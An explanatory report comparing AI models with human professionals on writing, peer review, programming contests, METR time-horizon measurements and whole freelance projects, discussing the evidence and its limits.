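Academic journals ask experts to review papers before publication, and AI now writes such reviews too. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 human reviews of 124 papers with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Times Higher Education reported in *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* (2026). King had hoped to find good reasons to keep using people. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on colleagues' drafts.

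OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as the judge, preferred the AI review every time. Three former editors of leading journals looked at ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. That matches 26 of 30 judgements, a clear preference but based on few reviews. The gap between 87% and 100% is too small to show that the AI judge was biased, although Maynard's experience gives some reason to suspect it.

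A more serious objection, which Musgrave makes in *The Machine Starts*, is that the judges never saw the papers. An editor who hasn't read a paper can tell whether a review is clear, thorough and polite, but not whether its criticisms are correct or whether it has missed the paper's main flaw. The judges also scored the reviews against a fixed list of criteria, which rewards covering everything, whereas Musgrave thinks a good human reviewer picks out the few problems that matter most. Musgrave had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's paper, and it criticised the paper for claiming too much.

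A trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, partly answers this objection because it surveyed people who knew the papers, including their authors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine measures of quality and the human reviews on the other three, even though the AI reviews were labelled as AI. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. But only 14% said an AI review had changed how they saw the paper, and authors were almost evenly divided on whether it had raised important points that the human reviewers had missed.

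*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses a different test and gets the opposite result. It measures how well the scores in human and AI reviews predicted which papers ICLR 2026, another AI conference, would accept. Across 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected paper about 82% of the time, and a higher AI score about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap narrowed to 80% for human scores and 75% for AI scores.

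However, people made those decisions, and they may have trusted the human reviews more. A reviewer can also be right about a paper that the conference wrongly rejects. The finding that human scores were closer to the conference's decisions is useful to an editor who wants to reproduce those decisions, but it doesn't show that the human reviews were more accurate.

Planting errors in papers avoids this problem because the researchers know what a reviewer should find. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers read medical papers with deliberate flaws, such as a faulty method of randomly assigning patients to treatments, and found an average of 27% of the flaws. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the papers to 15 language models. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish report on the experiment, says that Claude Opus 5.5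 found 96% of the errors and the weakest model found more than half.

The comparison is unfair to the reviewers in that nobody had asked them to list every error. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw on page two has little reason to keep reading, while an AI continues to the end. Even so, reviewers who searched for every flaw could at best have done slightly better than the AI's 96%. AI may already be at or near the limit in finding errors, which is the part of reviewing that depends least on how well the review is written.

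### Who supplies the subject, and how much the writing costs

Every writer in these studies, human or AI, got a good deal of help with what to say. The literary brief said what should happen in the passage. The law professors supplied the questions, the reviewers had a paper in front of them, and ChatGPT got its argument from Manzoor's column. Even Maynard's paper began with ideas that Maynard had developed over decades. According to the containment argument, finding something worth saying is the part of writing that can depend on almost any other ability, and the AI didn't have to do it in these tests.

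The people got the same brief as the AI, so the comparisons are fair in that respect. But a fixed brief may help the AI more. A novelist imitating Han Kang from a summary can't use the things that make their own work worth reading, such as a strange childhood or an obsession with boats. If both sides could choose the subject, trained writers might do better against AI, or they might do worse, since AI is trained on text about far more subjects than they have read about.

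The literary passages were short partly because the models of the time couldn't keep a long story coherent without help, which Chakrabarty and colleagues expected to change. They also argued that 450 words are enough to show the voice and style that a writer has to sustain over a book. That is reasonable for style, but a passage that short can't show whether a plot resolves in a satisfying way or whether a character stays interesting for 300 pages.

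The limited evidence on whole books points the other way. Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, describes a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published books, which found that books with signs of AI writing sold less well than the others. Sales also depend on covers, advertising and reputation, and people who publish AI books may put less effort into these. The lower sales are therefore weak evidence that the books were worse, but they show that success with short passages doesn't automatically carry over to the book market.

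Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated that fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words would cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The writers in their study would charge about $25,000 for a book manuscript of that length. The median cost is 99.7% lower, but it pays for raw text that somebody would still have to plan, assemble and edit, while the writers' fee pays for a finished manuscript.

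If this extra work took an editor 300 hours at $50 an hour, the AI manuscript would cost $15,081, and the saving would fall to about 40%. Only $81 of that cost would be for the AI. Fine-tuning is needed only once per author, so the raw text of a second book would cost about $3, but the editor would charge as much as before. Maynard's paper took a couple of days of work with the AI and another three days of rewriting, so most of its cost was probably a person's time too.

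For shorter work, AI's cost advantage is easier to defend. Musgrave estimates that a review from a service like Harvard's costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, while an AI review costs cents. An editor might need an hour to check the AI's criticisms against the paper, but an editor also has to read a human review with some care. Musgrave calls the economic case for AI reviews close to irrefutable but still opposes using them to replace human judgement.

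### Better than typical professionals, or superhuman

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on a blog, some by AI and some by award-winning authors, and asked readers to rate them and guess which ones AI had written. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reported that readers preferred the AI's stories and couldn't reliably identify them.

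| Test | Length | Brief | Judges | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, prompt only | Up to 450 words | Imitate an author, with the content supplied | 28 trained and 516 general readers | Writers from creative-writing programmes | Trained readers preferred people; general readers preferred the AI's quality |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuned | Up to 450 words | The same | The same | The same | Both groups preferred AI |
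| Lawrence's blog test | About 350 words | Fantasy story | Blog readers | Award-winning authors | Readers preferred AI |
| Manzoor | About 700 words | Column with a set argument | One university class | One columnist | Most preferred AI |
| *Bot or not* | Short story | Fiction | 1,682 adults | Three human stories | AI rated higher |
| Nyarko and colleagues | Short answer | Answer a student's question | 16 law professors | The same professors | AI won 75% |
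| King and Worthington | Peer review | Review a given paper | Three former editors and an AI | Paid academic reviewers | AI won 87% with editors, 100% with the AI |
| *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* | Peer review | Review a given paper | Survey respondents, including authors | The conference's reviewers | AI preferred on six of nine measures |

The law study gives the strongest support for the claim that AI is better than typical professionals, because working professionals wrote the human answers and other professionals judged them. The peer-review studies support the claim for thoroughness and presentation, and the results on planted errors suggest that it also holds for spotting flaws in method. Fine-tuned AI was better than a typical graduate of a good writing programme at imitating an author for 450 words, but trained readers rated its quality only slightly higher. The tests with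 general readers support a weaker claim, that many people like AI's short fiction at least as much as the human fiction it was compared with.

None of the tests shows that AI is superhuman at writing. The law study comes closest, since NotebookLM lost to none of the sixteen professors. But if those sixteen were a random sample of contracts professors, the best of them would on average be at about the 94th percentile of the profession, because the expected rank of the best of n people is n/(n + 1). An AI that matched that person would be "Expert" on Morris and colleagues' scale, two levels below "Superhuman". Hundreds of professors might write better answers, or none might, and sixteen is too small a sample to tell which.

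In the literary study, nobody asked readers whether the AI's passages were better than the originals by authors such as Atwood and Han Kang, even though readers saw the original beside the two imitations when they judged style. Lawrence's test included prize-winning writers, but it used so few stories that one author writing below their usual standard could have changed the result. To show that AI was superhuman even at very short fiction, researchers would need many stories from each of the best living writers, as well as judges whom those writers accepted.

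None of these studies put AI essays through ordinary marking for an exam or a university course, so they leave out exam answers, where defenders of the category have one of their better cases. They also leave out original reporting. A journalist may spend a month persuading a frightened witness to talk and then write 800 plain words about what the witness saw. A blind comparison of prose would not measure that work, and an AI with the same notes might well write the better article.

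## Does winning programming contests mean being better at software work?

Programming contests avoid most of the difficulties of judging essays. All the contestants get the same problems and the same time limit, and a computer marks their programs by running them on hidden tests. Some contests attract the best competitive programmers in the world, so an AI that wins one of these has beaten them.

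The AtCoder World Tour Finals, which takes place in Japan every year, is one of the most prestigious programming contests. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) describes its two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants write programs that efficiently find exact answers to difficult mathematical problems. In the heuristic division, they try to get the highest score they can on an open-ended problem. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, narrowly won the heuristic division in 2025, beating 11 other people and an OpenAI model that had led for most of the ten-hour contest. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division.

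In July 2026 OpenAI's system won both the heuristic and algorithm divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem that they thought would suit people, but Dębiak said the system "completely demolished" the human contestants. He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the twelve human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300.

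This is superhuman performance in the strict sense. The finalists were among the strongest in the world, the scoring didn't depend on taste, and the margin was too wide to be explained by a bad day. It also came quickly. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, published early in 2025, reported that the very best people still solved more contest problems than OpenAI's o3. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the company's system couldn't have solved most of the 2026 AtCoder problems six months earlier.

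A second result comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) ran an AI on the 2026 problems during the contest, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best student scored 498.27. The AI had the same hours, internet ban and limit of 50 submissions per problem as the students, but the organisers didn't supervise the run.

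The AI made its submissions in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote up to 200 programs per problem, submitted ten different ones, and used their scores to guide the next round. In the last round, it wrote up to 1,000 programs and chose the final ten by running them on its own test cases. In total, it could write up to 1,800 programs for a single problem, using as many as 760 specialised chips. Ficek and colleagues say that the AI had the same time and submission limits as the students but not the same resources. In five later runs with a simpler procedure, the AI averaged 521.72, but its worst score was 495.0, slightly below the best student's.

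The IOI score shows that the AI was better than every contestant, but not that it was better than every human, since an AtCoder finalist might well beat the best secondary-school student. By October, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reported that another system had scored a perfect 600 on the same problems. Nobody can beat that score, but the problems had been public for some time by then.

| Contest | AI | General or specialised | AI's result | Best human result |
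|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic, 2025 | OpenAI reasoning model | General | Second place | First place |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 (university teams) | Several OpenAI reasoning models | General | All 12 problems | No team solved all 12 |
| AtCoder heuristic, 2026 | OpenAI system | General | First place | Second place |
| AtCoder algorithm, 2026 | OpenAI model with a small amount of added software | General | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
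| IOI problems, 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron, trained further on contest problems | Specialised | 535.4 points | 498.27 points |

Minaiev compared the model behind the AtCoder algorithm result to GPT-5.6, a general model that OpenAI was about to release. The added software let the model spend more computing on each problem. That result is therefore narrow performance by a general system. Ficek and colleagues' AI is closer to a narrow system, because they trained it on solutions to contest problems and adapted it for this event. Specialising clearly helped their model, but OpenAI won without a specialised one.

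### From contest problems to longer tasks

Contest problems differ from most paid programming because they come with a full description of what the program has to do, and nobody has to maintain the program afterwards. METR, which evaluates AI models, tries to measure some of this difference by testing models on tasks of very different lengths. METR's David Rein gives examples in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking which of several files probably contains a password takes a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the hardest tasks is to attack a modified version of MD5, an old method of making short fingerprints of data.

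METR turns the results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks as fast as they can and averages the successful times. It uses the geometric mean, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the average. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the curve can be written as

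p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of success, h is the time horizon and β is a measure of how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is h/4^(1/β). So if β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes.

The horizon measures difficulty, and an AI that succeeds at a task usually finishes much faster than a person would. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

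The people in METR's comparison group are skilled, but they aren't the best in the world. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most went to a leading university. They start each task without knowing the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, since somebody who already knew the code might be much quicker.

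By early 2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had enlarged the set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of five to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to eight hours or 20. Longer tasks are expensive to add. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off to do it.

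METR added harder tasks for its November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026 but by March thought this was much too low. The original guess was fairly close, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

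The models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. That makes them at least as good as typical professionals who are new to a project. This is a weaker claim than the AtCoder result supports, but it covers more of what programmers do.

Models did worse where the work needed judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR's staff design such tests for a living, so their standard was presumably high, and the result would mean more if they had accepted many designs by people under the same conditions. Still, it is striking that models that can do a day's programming produced no design the staff considered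 useful. The same article reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

### Objections to METR's tasks

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's earlier results provide almost no evidence about whether AI could replace professionals. One of his complaints is that the tasks are artificial. A computer scores them automatically, no other people or AIs are involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt, and the surroundings don't change while the model works. METR had itself noted these differences and rated its tasks for "messiness". None of the models it tested in early 2025 succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

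Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Of the 35 groups of longer tasks that Witkin could identify, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. Models might have learned from this material in training, which could inflate METR's figures. But this can't explain the 2026 contest results, because the IOI problems weren't public when the AI solved them and the AtCoder system had no internet access.

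METR's human times have also been criticized. METR had an average of about three successful attempts per task, mainly from people its staff knew, and it paid them by the hour. Witkin objects that slow workers earned more, but METR also offered bonuses for speed. Suppose a task takes four hours on average, the pay is $60 an hour, and the fastest worker gets a $240 bonus. Taking an extra hour earns $60. With three people on the task, an average worker has a one-in-three chance of the bonus, which is worth $80 on average. The incentive to work slowly is weak at best.

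METR accepts much of the criticism. It says its tasks are much cleaner than real work, that AI agents do worse on messier ones, and that its human completion times are probably too long because the people doing the tasks lacked context. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job. But METR defends the trend, and has found similar exponential growth in other domains, although the horizons themselves differ widely. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports that one of the original researchers has also argued, in reply to critics, that the central findings stand.

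If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same, which supports METR. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this more carefully by recalculating METR's results under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be five hours or 28. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28–47% longer, so the errors don't all bias the horizons in the same direction.

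If METR's strongest workers did the hardest tasks, their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are, which could distort the trend itself. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this. On the present evidence, though, Witkin's criticisms weaken a statement like "this model can do 12 hours of work" more than the claim that models are improving very fast.

### Faster developers and acceptable code

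METR has also studied programmers who use AI on projects they know well. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, which summarises METR's work, notes that the models of early 2025 made the developers 19% slower. The developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster.

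The slowdown surprised many people because the models of that time could do about half of the hour-long tasks in METR's own tests. But the developers already knew their projects, so they worked quickly without help and could see faults in the AI's code that a newcomer would have missed. They could easily spend more time writing instructions, waiting and correcting than the AI saved them. That they wrongly thought they were faster is also a reason to be cautious about the commercial test, because a buyer who can't tell whether a tool helps may keep paying for one that doesn't.

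METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested the opposite but was harder to interpret. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The real gain was probably larger, because some developers didn't want to work without AI and so declined to take part or held back tasks. METR concluded that the data were unreliable and began changing the study's design.

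One way around the problem is to let every participant use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training a model run faster. They were randomly assigned to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, but it suggests that the help improved a lot within a year, at least for a task where success can be measured by timing a program.

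Speed and test results can leave out much of what makes code acceptable. A change can pass every test and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code, or break a part of the program that no test covers. METR asked maintainers of several open-source projects, the people who decide which changes to include and who look after the code afterwards, to review changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

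Maintainers also rejected some human changes that the projects had accepted, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and a chance to revise, so a fairer process would have raised the agents' acceptance rate. Newer models would probably do better too. But a test score twice the acceptance rate is a serious error for anyone using it to decide whether to replace a programmer. METR says elsewhere that models' results "drop substantially" when people judge the whole piece of work.

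"Write code that passes these tests" and "write a change that the project will accept" are tasks with different boundaries, even when the request is worded identically. The acceptance rate is also the figure to use in the earlier calculation of cost per accepted result.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI

AI companies now publish figures about their own work, which is closer to ordinary employment than a benchmark is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

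The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. The figures below also come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
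| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Starting training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models and serving them to users | 25% |

The categories overlap, and some of the gaps may exist because the tasks in one category are longer. The Russian report also notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved. The figures understate the real improvement if researchers moved on to harder requests, and overstate it if they learned to avoid requests that usually failed.

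In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research division, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's people to keep the best AI agents for three months. That is a substantial part of the way to the AI Futures Project's all-or-nothing thresholds. But the same staff thought they were better than AI at choosing research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They also credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. One researcher was far from sure that the human advantage in choosing ideas would last.

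In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam (2026) takes these figures as evidence that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam uses the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, because an employer would rarely accept an agent that failed half the time. After allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, Naam estimates this horizon at about 16 minutes for agents at OpenAI. Google's figures give about nine minutes. Extrapolating from METR's earlier results would predict horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

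Putting OpenAI's own percentages into METR's curve gives a rough check on this. The calculation below represents each range of lengths by its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

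Two percentages are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond the task lengths they are based on. With that caveat, the horizon at the 50% level doubled about every five months, fairly close to the pace METR reports, while the horizon at the 80% level barely grew. The agents became able to do many more long tasks but still failed at a fair number of short ones. That would happen if they failed at certain kinds of work regardless of length, as the breakdown by kind of work suggests.

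Naam therefore seems right about work that an employer needs done reliably, which matters to anyone planning to replace staff. The argument is weaker as a general claim that progress is slow. The size of the gap also depends on whose speed each group uses to estimate human time. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires. METR's longest horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's figures, so this difference in speed alone could account for most of the gap at the 50% level. At the 80% level, even after adjusting for a tenfold difference, OpenAI's tasks would still be only about a third as long as METR's earlier results would predict.

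### One domain or several

If a domain is supposed to group tasks that an AI does about equally well, coding is several domains. General models from OpenAI can beat every competitive programmer, yet agents at the same company complete only a quarter of the tasks that involve writing code to serve its models. Knowing that both activities are programming wouldn't have helped anyone predict this gap. The containment argument partly explains it, because a program that serves millions of users, unlike a contest program, has to fit thousands of decisions that other people have already made.

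How easily a task can be checked predicts AI's strength at it better than the subject matter does. Contest problems and METR's coding tasks are checkable, meaning that somebody can score the result quickly and without dispute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that correct answers in both are easy to verify automatically. Easy checking matters because developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can score millions of attempts at a sorting program overnight. Nobody can do that for proposals about what a laboratory should research next, since it may take a year to find out whether a proposal was good.

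Problems in the AtCoder heuristic division are open-ended, and nobody knows the best possible solution, but a computer can score any solution within seconds, and AI still won. METR's philosophical arguments had no such scorer, and there the models did worse than people. On this evidence, a task is hard for AI because there is no quick and trusted way to tell good answers from bad, not because it has many good answers, as essays do.

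OpenAI's breakdown fits the idea less well. Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, even though messages to colleagues are hard to score. Their lowest success rate was on code for serving models, which is comparatively easy to test because it either runs or doesn't and its speed can be measured. The law professors' preference for AI answers is another exception, since no computer can mark legal advice. A model can become good at work that is hard to check during training, for example by carrying over what it learned from another kind of task.

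A better boundary depends on both how easily the work can be checked and how much of the necessary information the request contains. Contest problems include everything needed to solve them, as did the law students' questions. Serving code can be easy to test, but writing it requires knowledge of a large existing system and of agreements that nobody wrote down. A useful test of AI ability is hard to check, and a request to design one leaves out much of the necessary information, which would explain why the models did so badly at it. This account is based on a small number of cases, several of them from companies measuring their own work, and new results could easily overturn it.

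Firms can also make some of their everyday programming more like a contest without waiting for a better model. They could write down their unwritten rules and turn their maintainers' usual complaints into automatic tests. Somebody would still have to decide what the tests should check. That job resembles designing evaluations, and METR's staff found nothing the models produced useful for that work.

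## Do results on single tasks add up to whole jobs?

AI researchers have given a much later date for machines that can do every job than for machines that can do every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Together they gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116.

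The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers. It defined "full automation of labor" as achieved when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than workers. For both, respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

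| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance, 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

The two dates are hard to reconcile because an occupation is either a set of tasks or one complicated task, so machines that beat workers at every task should also be able to do every occupation, or come close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. They suggest that the wording may have had an effect, or that people see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply.

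The two blocks of questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such an occupation may well lead people to choose a later date for all occupations.

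Question wording clearly affected answers elsewhere in the survey. When people were given years and asked for probabilities, their answers put an even chance of AI doing every task 34 years away, compared with 17 years when they were given probabilities and asked for years. Since the format of a question can double the forecast, the 69-year gap is weak evidence that jobs contain something that tasks leave out.

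The dates also reflect opinion in 2023, before most of the AI models discussed below existed. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published newer forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) said 2047. These dates are for occupations but are close to the older survey's date for tasks. The comparison is loose, because the newer question leaves out physical jobs and any date after 2100, and both choices make the forecast earlier.

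### Twenty steps in a row

A simple calculation gives a better reason than the survey to doubt that success at tasks carries over to jobs. Suppose a job has n steps that must all succeed, and an AI succeeds at each with probability p. If the failures are independent, the AI completes the whole job with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed | Number of steps with an even chance of overall success |
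|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | about 14 |
| 97% | 54% | about 23 |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 693 |

An AI that gets 95% of tasks right would fail most jobs that require 20 tasks in a row. Raising its success rate on single tasks to 99% would more than double the number of jobs it completes.

But people make mistakes too. If a person is 97% reliable at each step and an AI is 99% reliable, the AI's lead grows from two points on a single step to 27 points on the whole job. So if an AI were more reliable than people at every step, its advantage would be larger on whole jobs, and compounding errors can't explain why survey respondents expected jobs to take so much longer. The arithmetic is mainly a reason to be wary of AI scores that aren't compared with people's. However, people often notice their own mistakes later in a job and fix them, an ability that tests of separate tasks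 don't measure.

The assumption of independence often fails. An AI that can't read scanned drawings will fail at every step that involves one, but may do well at jobs without any. At 95% reliability per step, an AI would complete 95% of 20-step jobs if all its failures fell in one job out of twenty, compared with 36% if failures were independent. It would complete none if every job contained exactly one failure. The completion rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 95%. At 99% reliability per step, it could be anywhere from 80% to 99%.

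Each step in a job can also depend on the quality of earlier ones. A test usually supplies clean material for each task, but in a job the AI has to work from whatever it produced before. Its summary of a document may pass a test of summarizing but leave out a figure it later needs for the budget. Scores on separate tasks then make the AI look more reliable than it would be over the whole job.

A person can repair much of this. If each step is 95% reliable, a 20-step job contains one failure on average. Someone who catches and fixes four in five failures raises the reliability of each step to 99% and the share of jobs completed from 36% to 82%. This works if the failures are easy to see and quick to fix. It doesn't help much with an email that has already gone to the wrong client, or a misunderstanding of the brief that nobody notices until the end.

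The weakness may also be in a single step. If an AI is 99.9% reliable at nineteen steps of a job and 50% reliable at the twentieth, it completes 49% of jobs. A person who takes over the weak step and always gets it right raises this to 98%. The employer still needs that person, but perhaps for only an hour a week. The person may need much longer if the step requires knowing everything that happened in the other nineteen.

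### Single deliverables and whole projects

GDPval, OpenAI's test of paid work, scores individual tasks. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped to design the tasks, which come from 44 mostly digital occupations. The 1,320 tasks each take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote from a price list. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, then choose the better one or call it a tie.

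By early 2026 AI was winning most of these comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top scorer that February, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% and tied 14%, for a score of 74%.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 whole freelance projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers. One client wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another wanted an accurate floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 (median $200).

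Three evaluators compare each AI submission with the professional's. It passes if most of them think it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but a design could meet every item and still fall below a professional standard. Manus, the best AI agent in October 2025, produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports pass rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5.

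Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data from human experts, lists scores for two of the same models on both GDPval's public tasks and an extended set of its own. Its scoring may differ from OpenAI's.

| Model | GDPval's public tasks | Mercor's extended set | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 15.8% |

Fable 5 does worse than Opus 4.8 on the public tasks and better on the other two tests. The public tasks may no longer separate the strongest models well. But even on Mercor's harder set, Fable 5 scores about four times as high as it does on the Remote Labor Index.

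In principle, that could be because a project is larger than a task. If a freelance project consisted of independent pieces, each as hard as one of Mercor's tasks, then between four and five pieces per project would produce the rates for both models. Some of the failures also seem to come from having to handle several pieces together. Among the first agents' submissions, 36% were incomplete and 15% were inconsistent. An inconsistency such as a house that looks different from one picture to the next can't occur when a person orders only one picture.

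But the most common fault, in 46% of submissions, was poor quality, and another 18% had corrupted files. Either fault can occur in a single task. The Center for AI Safety found that AI models didn't do worse on projects that had taken people longer. If every extra hour added more pieces that could go wrong, the longest projects should have had the lowest scores.

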